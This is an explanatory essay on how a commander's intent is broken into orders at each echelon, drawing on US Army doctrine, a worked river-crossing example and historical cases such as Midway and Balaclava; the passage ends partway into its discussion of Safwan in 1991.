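# How a commander's intent is broken down into orders, and what is lost or kept at each level

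## What are an order and a commander's intent?

An army turns one person's decision into the actions of thousands by passing orders down a chain of command. A general tells a few subordinate commanders what he wants. Each works out what that requires of the units below and writes new orders for them. This repeats at each level until a sergeant tells a tank driver where to stop. *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's main manual on how commanders direct their forces, defines an order as any spoken, written or signalled communication that conveys instructions from superiors to subordinates.

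The commander's intent is the part of an order that explains why the operation is taking place and what situation it should produce. Commanders include it because instructions go out of date. If a bridge is down or the enemy has left the hill, a subordinate who knows the intent as well as the instructions can look for another way to achieve the same result.

### Echelons and the written order

An echelon is a level of command. A handover is the passing of an order from one echelon to the one below, including the rewriting done at the lower echelon. The U.S. Army defines echelons by their parts, not headcount. A company is two or more platoons with a headquarters and a limited capacity to support itself, and a brigade combat team is a headquarters with at least two manoeuvre battalions and the support they need. The sizes below are therefore rough American figures. Sizes differ between countries,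 and a tank unit has far fewer people than an infantry unit of the same level.

| Echelon | Usual commander | Rough size | Main parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division | Major general | 10,000 to 15,000 | Several brigades |
| Brigade | Colonel | 3,000 to 5,000 | Several battalions |
| Battalion | Lieutenant colonel | 400 to 1,000 | Several companies |
| Company | Captain | 60 to 200 | Several platoons |
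| Platoon | Lieutenant | 16 to 40 | Four vehicles, or three to four squads |
| Crew or squad | Sergeant | 3 to 9 | One vehicle, or one group on foot |

Between the division commander and a single tank there are five handovers. At the upper levels the order is a document, the operation order, and its standard American form has five paragraphs:

1. Situation: the enemy, the ground, and the friendly units above and alongside.
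2. Mission: what the unit must do and why, in a sentence.
3. Execution: how the commander means to do it, and the tasks of each subordinate unit.
4. Sustainment: supply, repair and medical care.
5. Command and signal: where the commander will be, who takes over if he falls, and how units communicate.

An order contains more than one intent. In the Army's usual layout, paragraph 1 gives the superior's mission and intent under friendly forces, and paragraph 3 opens with the commander's own intent. The Marine Corps has used a similar layout. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent Defined* assigns the higher commander's intent to paragraph 1b and the unit commander's own to paragraph 3a(2).

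The division commander's intent appears in paragraph 3 of the division's order and again in paragraph 1 of the brigade's and battalion's orders. The battalion's order includes it because the Army asks commanders to understand the intent of the two commanders above them (the two-levels-up rule), and the order format has room for both. Paragraph 1 of the company's order contains the battalion and brigade commanders' intents instead. The division commander's own words no longer appear there, so the company sees only the parts of that intent that the brigade and battalion commanders built into their own.

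### Task, purpose, mission, intent and concept

Soldiers use several related terms for the content of an order, and these are easier to tell apart with an example than with definitions. Suppose a brigade has to cut the road that supplies an enemy-held town beyond a river, and one of its battalions has to open the way across the river.

| Term | Meaning | Example from the battalion's order |
|---|---|---|
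| Task | What the unit must do | Seize the north bridge. |
| Purpose | The reason for the task | To let the brigade cross the river. |
| Mission | Task and purpose together, with who, when and where | The battalion seizes the north bridge by 0500 to let the brigade cross the river. |
| Commander's intent | The wider reason, and the situation at the end | The brigade must reach the supply road before the enemy's reserve does. At the end, heavy vehicles can cross the river and the enemy can no longer fire on the crossing. |
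| Concept of operations | How the subordinate units work together, and in what order | One company crosses upstream by boat and takes the far bank, a second then drives over the bridge, and a third waits in reserve. |

Seizing the bridge is a specified task because the superior's order includes it. Checking the bridge for explosives is an implied task because it is not in the order, but the battalion cannot succeed without it.

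Purpose and intent are the easiest terms to confuse. The intent should give the broader purpose that connects the unit's operation to the superior's plan. The U.S. Army tells commanders not to repeat the "why" from the mission statement in the intent. The intent may also list key tasks, which the force as a whole must do rather than any particular unit, such as controlling a piece of ground.

In practice, commanders also do not always separate intent from the concept of the operation. Dotterer's *Commander's Intent*, based on observations from exercises at an American training centre, describes company commanders who issued such long guidance under the heading of intent that it became hard to distinguish from the concept. He blames this habit for units carrying out missions inadequately.

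### How armies define intent

The current American definition comes from joint doctrine, which covers all the services, and the Army repeats it in its command manual and glossary. It defines commander's intent as a "clear and concise expression of the purpose of the operation" and of the military end state the commander wants. According to the definition, the statement also gives the staff a focus and helps subordinate and supporting commanders achieve the desired results without further orders, even when events depart from the plan. The 2019 command manual appears to be still in force, because USAREUR-AF's *Army Doctrine Publications (ADP) Crosswalk Table* (2026), an unofficial draft from the Army's headquarters for Europe and Africa, lists no later edition.

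The Army also expects commanders to write the intent themselves and, where possible, deliver it face to face. Anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long, and soldiers two echelons down should be able to remember the intent.

Field Marshal William Slim, who commanded British and Indian troops in Burma in the Second World War, gave a British version that the U.S. Army quotes. Others wrote most of the dozens of operation orders issued in his name, but he wrote the intention himself. He called it usually the shortest paragraph and always the most important, because it states "just what the commander intends to achieve", and he wanted every action in the army to follow from it. Slim describes an expression of will that dominates the whole order, whereas the American definition describes an aid for people who may have to act without orders and requires an end state, which Slim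 does not mention.

American writers have also disagreed about what a statement of intent should contain. *Commander's Intent Defined* makes the end state compulsory and the purpose optional, which is nearly the reverse of what the word "intent" suggests. Another article, the Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent*, recommends including purpose, method and end state, and criticizes statements several pages long in which no reader can find the purpose. Whether to include method matters because each sentence about it takes a choice away from the subordinate.

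### Where the idea came from

The idea of a commander's intent is older than the term. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, held that no plan reaches with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. He wanted orders to give the objective and the specific missions, and to leave tactical detail to the commander on the spot. *Commander's Intent*, Patterson's history of the concept in the US Army, begins its account of the origins with the principle that subordinate headquarters must understand the object of an order, so that they can attain it even when conditions force them to depart from its letter. American officers studied the Prussian victories closely, and one of them, Eben Swift, modelled the five-paragraph order on a German author's work. When the Army published its first formal doctrine in 1905, the second paragraph of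 the order was titled "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". A year later, however, Swift wrote that of the commander's subordinates, only his staff needed to know his future intentions. According to Patterson, the Army's long argument over how much subordinates need to know began with that remark.

The revival came in 1982 with a new edition of FM 100-5, the Army's principal manual on operations, written for a battlefield expected to be too chaotic for central control. *Comprehension or Confusion* (Coleman, 1991) traces how the manual adapted the German practice of *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics", after senior generals had agreed on it at a conference in April 1981. Coleman doubted that enough of the practice had been brought over. In Germany it was a habit of thought developed over some eighty years, and he found the American manuals inconsistent about what intent was. The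 1993 edition of FM 100-5, which Dotterer quotes, defined intent as a concise expression of purpose that describes the desired end state and that people two echelons below the issuing commander must understand. Patterson, writing in 1995, still saw no definition that the whole Army accepted.

### What a commander leaves unsaid

All of these definitions concern a statement. Canadian defence researchers Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann argued in *Re-conceptualizing Command and Control* (2002) that the statement is the smaller part of what a subordinate needs. They call it explicit intent, which covers everything the commander has made public in the order, in briefings and in answers to questions. Implicit intent is what the commander expects but doesn't say. Some of it is personal, such as how much risk the commander tolerates. Some comes from military training and tradition, and the deepest layer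 comes from the values of the society in which the commander grew up.

Pigeau and McCann use the term common intent for what makes coordinated action possible. It consists of the explicit intent that commander and subordinates share, plus any shared implicit intent that bears on the operation. Because it must be shared, an expectation that only the commander holds is implicit intent but not part of common intent. A sentence in the order that the subordinate has misread is not part of it either. Pigeau and McCann define command and control as the establishment of common intent to achieve coordinated action.

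U.S. Army doctrine relies on what orders leave unsaid. Commanders are told never to repeat in an order what standing procedures or common understanding already cover. This keeps orders short, but it works only if commanders and their subordinates actually share that understanding.

An exchange of letters from the American Civil War, which the Army reprints, illustrates common intent. On 4 April 1864 General Grant told General Sherman to move against Johnston's army, break it up, and get as far as he could into the enemy's interior. He left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Sherman sent it six days later and promised to keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant or against Banks, a third Union commander. In the printed passage of his letter, Grant had written only that all parts of the army should work together, and Sherman inferred the rest. Sherman's reply is also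 an early example of what armies now call a backbrief, in which a subordinate explains to his superior how he means to carry out an order before he acts.

### Fidelity and literal obedience

Fidelity is the degree to which a subordinate's orders and actions serve the superior's purpose within the superior's limits, even when the original task no longer fits the situation. The 1944 edition of FM 100-5, as quoted in a later Army text, gives commanders nearly the same test for their own decisions by asking whether each decision will further the higher commander's intentions.

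Literal obedience can fail that test. Suppose the battalion in the example reaches the river at 0430 and finds the north bridge destroyed, while a patrol reports a ford three kilometres south that will carry heavy vehicles. If the battalion seizes what is left of the bridge, it has followed the order, but the brigade still can't cross. The battalion commander can serve the purpose by abandoning that task and taking the ford instead, but only within the limits the brigade commander has set. If the brigade commander has closed the southern sector because friendly artillery is firing into it, going to the ford is unfaithful even if it would get the brigade across, and the battalion commander has to ask or find another place.

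The U.S. Army's *Operations* (2022) gives an example from the Battle of Midway in June 1942. American dive bombers from the carrier *Enterprise* flew to the coordinates their superiors had given them and found empty sea. Their leader, Clarence McClusky, had completed his task, which was to reach the coordinates, but had not achieved its purpose, which was to find the enemy carriers. He was out of radio range and low on fuel, but he kept searching, found a Japanese destroyer and followed it to the carriers. His attack, together with one by a squadron from the *Yorktown* that happened to arrive at the same moment, fatally damaged three of them.

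The Army chose that story to encourage initiative, but luck played a large part in it. John Waldron, another pilot in the same account, left a heading he believed was wrong and also found the Japanese fleet, but he lost his entire squadron because it had no fighter cover. Both men acted for the same purpose. Success is therefore a poor measure of fidelity to intent, which should be judged by the subordinate's decision, given what he knew and what his superior wanted.

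### Mission command, detailed command and software agents

Armies differ in how much of this judgement they ask for. Under mission command, the commander states the purpose and leaves the method to subordinates, while under detailed command he prescribes the method. Coleman, following the historian Martin van Creveld, describes this as a choice about which levels of command should deal with uncertainty. Under central control, information is passed up until the senior commander understands the situation well enough to give explicit directions. Under decentralised control, he accepts that he will not understand it fully and tries to make sure his subordinates know what result he wants. Most operations mix the two approaches, and soldiers still disagree about how much of each to use.

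Software can now be part of such a chain. A language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a large body of it. A language-model agent combines such a model with tools, memory and a control loop so that it can pursue a task over many steps. An agent that divides a task and assigns the parts is an orchestrator, and an agent that receives one part is a subagent. The assignment is a handover in the same sense as the one between a brigade and a battalion. The explicit intent is in the text that the orchestrator passes on, and the implicit intent is in whatever the subagent's training supplies.

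## How does one order become orders for every vehicle and soldier?

The number of orders grows quickly on the way down. If every commander has four subordinates, a division's order leads to orders for 4 brigades, 16 battalions, 64 companies, 256 platoons and 1,024 vehicle crews, or 1,364 orders in all. In practice, a commander often writes one document that gives each subordinate a separate task. If every commander does this, there are 341 documents, one from each commander from the division down to the platoons.

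A larger version of the earlier bridge example shows how they do it. A division must cross a river by dawn, at 0600, to cut the enemy's supply road on the far side. Its 1st Brigade must secure a crossing, and the brigade's 2nd Battalion must seize and hold a road bridge. One of the battalion's companies blocks a road, one of that company's platoons takes a position overlooking the road, and one of the platoon's vehicles watches a stretch of it. There is a ford that tanks can use three kilometres south of the bridge.

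### From the order received to the order issued

A battalion or any larger headquarters has a staff, a group of officers who specialise in intelligence, operations, supply and other fields. The U.S. Army's *Staff Organization and Operations*, a manual the Army has since replaced, gives the staff seven steps:

1. Receive the mission.
2. Analyse it.
3. Develop courses of action, which are possible ways of carrying it out.
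4. Analyse each course of action.
5. Compare them.
6. Get the commander's approval for one.
7. Produce the order.

American soldiers call this the military decision-making process. It takes practice, and the Army published a handbook, *Military Decision-Making Process*, because observers at exercises had seen staffs getting worse at it.

During mission analysis, the 2nd Battalion's staff mostly searches for everything the brigade's order requires the battalion to do, whether or not the brigade commander has written it down. Specified tasks, which are stated in the order, can be anywhere in it, including its annexes and map overlays, and some are very small. The U.S. Army's *Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* (2024) gives the example of sending two soldiers to help load ammunition. To find implied tasks, the staff compares the order with the ground, the enemy and what doctrine requires for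 each specified task. In the Army's example, a unit ordered to seize an objective learns that obstacles surround it, so breaching them becomes an implied task. The essential task is the one that achieves the assigned purpose, and it goes into the unit's mission statement.

For the 2nd Battalion the result might look like this:

| Kind of task | The battalion's tasks |
|---|---|
| Specified | Seize the road bridge by 0330. Hold it until the division has crossed. Send an officer to brigade headquarters. |
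| Implied | Search the bridge for explosives. Keep enemy vehicles off the road that leads to it from the east. |
| Essential | Seize the bridge and hold it. |

The brigade commander did not mention the east road. The battalion's intelligence officer noticed on the map that enemy tanks could use it to reach the bridge in twenty minutes, so the battalion commander will order a company to block it. For that company, it will be a specified task. Commanders and staff in the middle of the chain infer much of what the lowest units do, and those tasks do not appear in the division's order.

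The staff also notes what the battalion may not do, what it has to assume, what help it can expect, and what the units on either side are doing. It then restates the mission in a sentence that covers who, what, when, where and why: "The 2nd Battalion seizes the road bridge by 0330 and holds it so that the division's tanks can cross by dawn."

The purpose in a mission statement matters most if the plan fails. In an example from an older U.S. Army manual, *The Operations Process* (2006), a brigade secures an objective to prevent the enemy from crossing a river. If the enemy heads for a ford two kilometres away, subordinates who know the purpose can move to stop them without first asking for instructions. In the manual's second example, a regiment must seize an airport, but the mission statement gives no purpose. The soldiers can't tell whether their commander wants to use the airfield or only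 to deny it to the enemy, although the answer affects how they should attack.

The staff can now work out how to do it. The Army tells leaders to start from a decisive point, which is a place, event or other factor that gives a marked advantage to whoever acts on it. They build the course of action around this point and start again if they picked the wrong one. The battalion's staff picks the far end of the bridge, because enemy engineers there could still blow up the bridge. One course of action is to rush the bridge in vehicles, and another is to send a company across by boat to take the far end from behind. The staff plays each one through against the enemy's likely responses. The boats would be safer but could not get there before 0400, so the commander chooses the rush.

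The staff has to turn a course of action into tasks for particular units, and there is usually more than one way to do that. In an example from the 2006 manual, a commander wants to keep the enemy's reserve from interfering with a brigade's attack. His staff could request an air strike on the reserve, have helicopters and artillery suppress it, lure it away with a feint, or block its route. All four options serve the same purpose but use different units. The staff then writes each subordinate's task in the same form as its own unit's mission, with a purpose and normally without a method. The U.S. Army allows an exception when the commander wants a particular kind of action, such as a raid or an ambush.

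### Nesting and the main effort

The battalion commander gives his four companies these tasks:

| Company | Task | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A (main effort) | Seize the bridge and hold it. | So that the division's tanks can cross by dawn. |
| B | Block the east road. | So that the enemy cannot reach the bridge. |
| C | Fire on the enemy from the near bank. | So that A Company can get across. |
| D | Wait in reserve. | So that the battalion can take the bridge even if A Company fails. |

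Plans are nested when each subordinate's purpose contributes to his superior's. One can test this by starting with any company's task and repeatedly asking why. For example, B Company blocks the road to keep the enemy from reaching the bridge, and the bridge must stay in friendly hands so that the tanks can cross. If the answers don't lead to the battalion's purpose, the commander has either given the company unnecessary work or explained the work badly. According to the Army's infantry manual, platoon leaders' plans should be nested with the company's, and the company's with the battalion's, "whenever practical".

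The main effort is the subordinate unit whose task matters most at that moment. According to the U.S. Army, the main effort always accomplishes the purpose of the whole unit. As the main effort, A Company therefore has the same purpose as the battalion, while the other three companies' purposes concern A Company or the bridge. B Company's commander needs that purpose to know what he is protecting. But it is one step further from the reason for the operation, and he will pass it on to his own platoons.

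His position is common. If every commander names one of four subordinates as the main effort, only one crew in 1,024 belongs to the main effort at all five levels. For each of the other 1,023 crews, at least one commander above them has replaced the unit's purpose with a supporting one. Dividing the work requires these replacements, so nobody has made a mistake.

### How the levels share the time

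This planning takes time that the levels below also need. American soldiers therefore follow the one-third rule, under which a headquarters uses at most a third of the available time and leaves the rest to its subordinates. Suppose the division receives its order at 0300 and the first troops must move at 0300 the next day. If every headquarters uses exactly its third, the orders go out as follows.

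| Headquarters | Time it uses | Issues its order at |
|---|---|---|
| Division | 8 h | 1100 |
| Brigade | 5 h 20 min | 1620 |
| Battalion | 3 h 33 min | 1953 |
| Company | 2 h 22 min | 2215 |
| Platoon | 1 h 35 min | 2350 |

The crews have 3 hours and 10 minutes left, which is (2/3)⁵ or about 13 per cent of the original day. If each headquarters took half the remaining time instead of a third, they would have 45 minutes.

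Even when everyone keeps to the rule, the platoon leaders in this example receive their orders at 10:15 at night, when it is too dark to look at the ground. Warning orders are meant to prevent this by giving subordinates short advance notice that a full order is coming, along with whatever the commander already knows. A staff normally sends three. The first goes out when the mission arrives, the second after mission analysis, with the restated mission, and the third once the commander has chosen a course of action, with each subordinate's tasks. Subordinates can begin work after the first one and refine their plans as more arrives, which soldiers call parallel planning. If the division and brigade pass their first warning orders on promptly, B Company's platoon leaders can know by breakfast that they will probably be fighting near the river, and the battalion can send a patrol there in daylight.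 But subordinates are planning from a draft, so some of their work would have been wasted if the battalion commander had changed his mind and chosen the boats.

Coffman (2018), in *The Major's Guide to Hurting Soldiers*, argues that the one-third rule is meant for planning at short notice, and he prefers a fixed timetable for other planning. He blames late information for much of the strain on soldiers.

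### Companies and platoons

A company or platoon has no staff, so its leader does the same work with the help of a few subordinates. The Army's name for the method is troop leading procedures, and it has eight steps:

1. Receive the mission.
2. Issue a warning order.
3. Make a tentative plan.
4. Start any movement that is needed.
5. Reconnoitre.
6. Complete the plan.
7. Issue the order.
8. Supervise and refine.

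Mission analysis takes place in the third step and covers the same specified, implied and essential tasks. Unlike the staff procedure, this one includes movement and reconnaissance, because in a small unit the person who makes the plan also has to get everybody moving.

Major Joe Perez, an analyst at the Center for Army Lessons Learned, works through a case in the U.S. Army's *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* (2025). He points out that officers' courses usually allow four to eight hours for a planning exercise, whereas in the field a tired lieutenant may have one or two. In his example an invented Captain Decker commands a company of mechanised infantry. Enemy troops have moved across the boundary with a neighbouring unit, and the battalion sends Decker a fragmentary order, which is a shortened operation order that changes an existing one. His company has to start moving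 in three hours. Under the one-third rule he has one hour to plan, and he divides it like this:

- 5 minutes to confirm the order with the battalion and send his own warning order by radio.
- 25 minutes to make a tentative plan and get what reconnaissance he can, perhaps from a small drone.
- 20 minutes to complete the plan with the company's other leaders.
- 10 minutes to issue the order.

In a warning order of only a few sentences, Decker tells the company that it will advance between two lines on the map, probably with two platoons forward and one behind, and that an enemy platoon is entering the area. Crews are to begin rehearsing, supply reports are due in twenty minutes, and leaders will meet in twenty-five. Decker can be this brief because the company's written procedures already describe that formation, each platoon's place in it and the rehearsals it requires.

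Decker also uses people in his own unit as a staff. His deputy writes the supply paragraph, the senior sergeant plans the evacuation of casualties, and the artillery officer updates the fire plan. Two of the platoon leaders each work out one thing the enemy might do, while the third updates the company's picture of the ground. This saves Decker time, and the platoon leaders help make the plan they will later receive as an order. But they also have to prepare their own platoons in the same half-hour.

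### What each level adds and leaves out

The U.S. Army still quotes a rule from its 1905 field regulations on what an order should contain. An order should include everything beyond the subordinate's own authority and nothing more, so that it does "not trespass on the province of the subordinate". A brigade commander, for example, has to set the boundary between two battalions' areas, because neither battalion can set it alone, but doesn't have to tell a battalion where to park its vehicles.

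Leaving too much out of an order can do as much harm as putting too much in. In the U.S. Army's *Planning*, an exercise observer describes a British battle group, a force of tanks and infantry, whose commander gave an order that stated only the intent. Both tank companies attacked hard and within that intent, but the order had not set when and where each would attack, which only their shared superior could do. They had no common timetable and were too far apart to support each other, so the enemy defeated them one at a time and then destroyed the infantry.

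This one exercise shows why the levels add times, places, routes and signals as an order goes down, but it does not show that detailed orders are better in general. How much detail they should add depends partly on who will receive the order. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Planning Effectively* advises giving less experienced subordinates more detailed plans, which require less judgement from them, and leaving experienced ones more latitude.

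In the river-crossing example, the five handovers might add and leave out the following:

| Handover | Task and purpose | Added | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division to 1st Brigade | Secure a crossing by 0430 so that the division can cross by dawn. | The brigade's area, and the order in which the other brigades will cross. | The corps commander's plans beyond the supply road. |
| Brigade to 2nd Battalion | Seize the road bridge by 0330 and hold it so that the division's tanks can cross by dawn. | The choice of the bridge, artillery support, and a southern boundary. | The brigade staff's comparison of the bridge with the ford. |
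| Battalion to B Company | Block the east road by 0400 so that the enemy cannot reach the bridge. | The place for the roadblock, the route to it, and the signal for the artillery to stop. | The tanks and the dawn deadline. |
| Company to 1st Platoon | Take the ridge by the farm by 0400 so that the company can block the road. | The platoon's formation and the area it must cover with fire. | The bridge. |
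| Platoon to one vehicle | Watch the road from the mill to the bend so that the enemy cannot surprise the platoon. | A parking place, a code word, and when to open fire. | The roadblock. |

The "left out" column lists what is missing from the task and purpose that each unit receives. Some of this still appears in the higher commanders' intents, in paragraph 1 of the full order.

Signals and map markings are details that a subordinate can't invent for himself. The Army asks for a communications plan with a primary method, an alternate, and two more to fall back on, and everyone taking part has to know it. Decker adds as few new map markings as possible to his plan because, as Perez warns, people copy them wrongly onto their own maps or miss them. Such errors are separate from the losses in the table, which happen even when every soldier copies every word correctly.

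At the lowest level, an order may not include a purpose. The Sri Lanka Navy accepts in its planning doctrine that lower tactical units may have only tasks instead of a mission statement. The U.S. Army is stricter in its doctrine and expects leaders at every echelon to know what they have to do and why. A crew commander who hears "watch the road from the mill to the bend" over the radio has a clear order, but he may not learn the reason for it unless the platoon leader tells him.

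### The bridge collapses

At 0430 everything has gone to plan. A Company holds the bridge, B Company has driven over it and blocked the east road, the platoon is on its ridge, and the crew is watching its stretch. Then the bridge collapses under the division's first heavy vehicle. The ford is still usable, and dawn is ninety minutes away.

The standard order gives commanders their own mission and the intents of the two commanders above them. Which commanders can tell from their orders that the ford now matters depends on whether they look only at their mission or also at those intents.

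| Level | From its own mission | From the whole order |
|---|---|---|
| Division | Yes. It must cross the river, and any crossing will do. | Yes. |
| Brigade | Yes. Its task is to secure a crossing. | Yes. |
| Battalion | Yes, from the purpose. The task concerns the bridge, but tanks must still cross by dawn. | Yes. |
| Company | No. It was protecting a bridge that is no longer there. | Yes, if its commander remembers the brigade's intent. |
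| Platoon | No. The company can still block the road. | Perhaps. The battalion's intent mentions tanks that must cross by dawn. |
| Crew | No. The road still needs watching. | No. The company's intent goes no further than the bridge. |

The change comes at the company level because B Company is a supporting effort. A Company is at the same level, but its mission includes the battalion's purpose, so its commander can see at once that the tanks need another way across. Whether a unit's orders still show the purpose therefore depends on its role in the plan as well as its level.

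It also depends on wording. Had the brigade told the battalion to hold the bridge "to support the brigade's operation", the mission would have included a purpose, as required, but the battalion commander would have learned nothing from it. Even he would have had to look in the brigade's intent to find out why he was to hold the bridge.

Besides the purpose, a commander must know that the ford exists and that tanks can cross it. The brigade staff compared it with the bridge during planning but had no reason to include the comparison in an order about the bridge. The crew may be best placed to notice what is happening at the ford. Suppose a track to the ford leaves the road at the bend where their stretch ends, and at 0440 they see enemy trucks turn down it. Their job is to keep the platoon from being surprised, and the trucks are driving away from it. They could reasonably treat this as good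 news and wait to report it, although the brigade commander would want to know immediately.

The battalion commander sees that the ford matters, but it lies beyond the southern boundary the brigade set for him. He reports the collapse, asks permission to cross the boundary, and meanwhile sends D Company, his reserve, a warning order to prepare to move south.

The brigade commander now has to change the plan with a fragmentary order, which contains only what is different. The battalion is to secure the ford by 0530, and the boundary moves south. The purpose is still to let the division's tanks cross by dawn. The U.S. Army expects leaders to keep analysing their mission during the fight so that they can write such orders quickly. They need to be quick because the new order has to go down the same chain as the old one. If every headquarters took a third of the remaining ninety minutes, the brigade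 would use 30, the battalion 20, the company 13 and the platoon 9. The crew would have about 18 minutes to reach a new position in the dark. D Company, which already has its warning order, can start as soon as the battalion commander has his answer.

B Company also needs a new task, since the track to the ford now matters more than the road to the bridge. If the battalion commander radios only "move to the track junction and block it", B Company's commander will know where to go, but he won't know what to protect if he finds the enemy already past the junction. Adding "so that the enemy cannot reach the ford" takes about three seconds and lets him choose another place to stop them.

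## How does the meaning change on the way down?

In the river crossing, commanders left the tanks and the dawn deadline out of the lower orders because they had to divide the work. Intent can also change through mistakes at any of four points in a handover. The commander formulates his intent by deciding what he wants and why, then communicates it. The subordinate interprets what he receives, then implements it in his own orders and actions. The subordinate also formulates his own intent from what he has understood, so a misreading at one level looks like a deliberate choice at the next.

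### Eight ways to lose an intent

The river crossing could have gone wrong in at least eight ways.

| What goes wrong | Where it usually arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The commander omits the purpose. | Formulating | The brigade commander tells the battalion to hold the bridge and gives no reason. |
| The commander repeats his plan in place of the purpose. | Formulating | The battalion commander writes: "My intent is for A Company to rush the bridge while C Company fires." |
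| Two people understand a term differently. | Interpreting | A Company's commander has orders to "secure" the bridge, and he guards only the near end. |
| The superior assumes knowledge that the subordinate lacks. | Communicating | The brigade commander writes "the bridge" because he knows of only one. The company can see two. |
| The subordinate adds restrictions or pursues an aim of his own. | Implementing | B Company's commander wants to avoid losses, so he forbids his platoons to cross before daylight. |
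| Detail buries the point. | Communicating | The dawn deadline is on the third page of the intent. |
| The order arrives late, or after the situation has changed. | Communicating | D Company receives the order to move to the ford when the enemy is already there. |
| Two superiors want different things. | Formulating | The brigade commander wants D Company at the ford, but the division commander wants it to guard prisoners. |

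The middle column shows where each failure usually occurs, but there are exceptions. A commander may have a clear purpose but forget to pass it on, which is a failure to communicate. A subordinate who obeys an order literally when it no longer fits the situation fails to implement the intent.

American instructors who watch units in exercises describe several of these faults as routine. In observations that the Marine Corps Association published in 2001, Marine Corps trainers found commanders using the intent to set out what their units should do and how, which the trainers regard as guidance for planners. They also found that staffs had often written the intent for the commander and that its terms were inconsistent.

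In *Initiative and Intent*, a 1997 study written at an Army staff college, Ryan separates "intent", the broad aim of an operation, from "intentions", the plan for achieving it. He found that commanders and writers of doctrine had used the two words interchangeably since the Army's first manual of 1905. In *The Operational Commander's Intent*, Scace (1996) compared the manuals of the other services and found that the Marines treated intent as the reason for a task, the Air Force described it as an end state and a strategy, and the Navy's format for orders had no place for it under that name. Subordinates from these three services could therefore look for different things in the same commander's statement.

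A long statement of intent can get longer as it passes down. Dotterer describes company commanders who believed that their intent should mirror those of the battalion and brigade, so they included every element of the higher statements, which were already long and covered matters beyond a company's concern. Others could not write a short intent because a single battalion commander had given them several conflicting missions without telling them which mattered most.

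Carelessness is not always the cause. Krueger, who watched brigade headquarters at another training centre, thought that commanders considered their intent carefully but often approached it from a preconceived angle, as he wrote in *Commander's Intent and CCIR* (commander's critical information requirements). None of these instructors published counts, and their job was to find faults, so their remarks are better evidence that the faults are familiar than of how common they are.

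### Balaclava, 1854

On 25 October 1854, during the Crimean War, the British Light Brigade charged a Russian battery at the end of a valley, under fire from both sides. Lord Raglan, the British commander, had not meant it to attack that battery. His order passed through four men: General Airey, his senior staff officer, who wrote it down; Captain Nolan, who carried it; Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry; and Lord Cardigan, who commanded the Light Brigade.

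The fullest account by a participant is a speech Lucan made in March 1855, after the government had recalled him. It appears in Hansard, the parliamentary record, as *Report of the Battle of Balaklava*. Lucan was defending his reputation, but he also read out the orders he had received on the day of the battle.

Raglan sent the cavalry four orders at Balaclava, and the trouble began with the third. That morning the Russians had taken a line of small forts on a ridge, the Causeway Heights, along with nine British guns. Raglan ordered the cavalry to advance and "take advantage of any opportunity to recover the heights", and added that infantry would support them. Lucan moved forward but then waited thirty to forty minutes for the infantry, because he thought the cavalry was supporting them, when Raglan had made it the main effort. In a letter printed in Hansard, Lucan explained that he had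 formed up to support a movement by the infantry. Raglan replied that this was the wrong way round and that Lucan must have read the order "with very little attention", according to the text of his letter at Dickens Journals Online.

Lucan answered that the two infantry commanders had received no instructions to help him, and that the only Russians left on the heights were in or beyond a fort that cavalry could not be expected to storm. He and Raglan also disagreed about the text of the order. In Lucan's original, a full stop separated the sentence about the infantry from the words "Advance on two fronts", so those words applied to the cavalry. Raglan's copy had no full stop there, so the words applied to the infantry. Lucan admitted that he might have supplied the faulty copy himself.

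Raglan, watching from high ground, then decided that the Russians were removing the captured guns. In the fourth order he asked the cavalry to "advance rapidly to the front", pursue the enemy and "try to prevent the enemy carrying away the guns". According to the historian Hibbert, he meant the guns on the Causeway Heights. But the order as Airey wrote it did not mention the heights or identify the guns, and Lucan was down in the valley. According to the National Army Museum, the cavalry commanders could see only the Russian battery at the far end. Lucan said he could see neither enemy nor guns.

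Nolan also carried spoken instructions. Airey later told Lucan that he had given these first and had written the order down only as Nolan was turning his horse to leave. Nobody recorded the spoken instructions. By Lucan's account, Nolan told him that the cavalry must attack immediately, although the word "attack" was not in the written order. When Lucan asked where, Nolan pointed down the valley and said, "There, my Lord, is your enemy; there are your guns!" A shell killed Nolan at the start of the charge. An 1855 newspaper report, held by the National Library of New Zealand, quotes him differently, and its writer warned that the words came from statements made after his death.

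Lucan thought the attack useless and dangerous, but army regulations required officers to treat an order from a general's aide as if the general had delivered it in person. He also believed that the army would blame him for the loss of the guns if he refused. He told Cardigan to advance, Cardigan objected, Lucan replied that the order came from Raglan, and some 670 men rode down the valley. Lucan had not shown Cardigan the written order, and the army's commander-in-chief in London later criticised him for that.

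People have disagreed ever since about who was at fault. Raglan blamed Lucan, arguing that the fourth order repeated the third, so a careful reader would have known the guns were on the heights. Lucan replied that nobody had told him the two orders were connected, including Airey, who had signed both and came to his tent two days later to discuss the disaster. Lord George Paget, who rode in the charge and whose remarks History Home reprints, thought calmly asking Nolan which guns Raglan meant would have prevented it. He also blamed the government for placing Lucan over Cardigan. History Revealed's *The Charge of the Light Brigade* emphasises Nolan's contempt for both men, whom he considered timid.

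In *Better Reasons*, Austin disputes the case against Nolan. He writes that the cavalry had already refused a spoken order to retake the guns, that Raglan insisted on the attack against the advice of the French general Canrobert, and that Nolan died trying to turn the brigade south. If he is right, Nolan knew the correct target, and Lucan either misread his gesture or misreported it. Lucan denied that the Russians had moved any guns that day. If Lucan was right, Raglan's purpose rested on a mistake.

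The written order is the firmest evidence, and it could refer to either set of guns. It was already ambiguous when it left Airey's hands, because he and Raglan assumed that Lucan could see what they saw. The order came to mean the wrong guns when Nolan and Lucan spoke, but the only detailed account of that exchange comes from Lucan, who survived.

### Safwan, 1991

The 1991 case is better documented and caused far less harm. At the end of the Gulf War, General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded all American forces in the theatre, believed that his troops held a road junction near the Iraqi town of Safwan, but none were there. His orders had passed through General Yeosock of Third Army and General Franks of VII Corps to General Rhame of the 1st Infantry Division.

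In *Lucky War*, Swain (1994) reconstructs the night from headquarters logs. He was Third Army's historian during the war and is openly critical of Schwarzkopf's memoir, so his judgements about blame need more caution than the times he gives for events.

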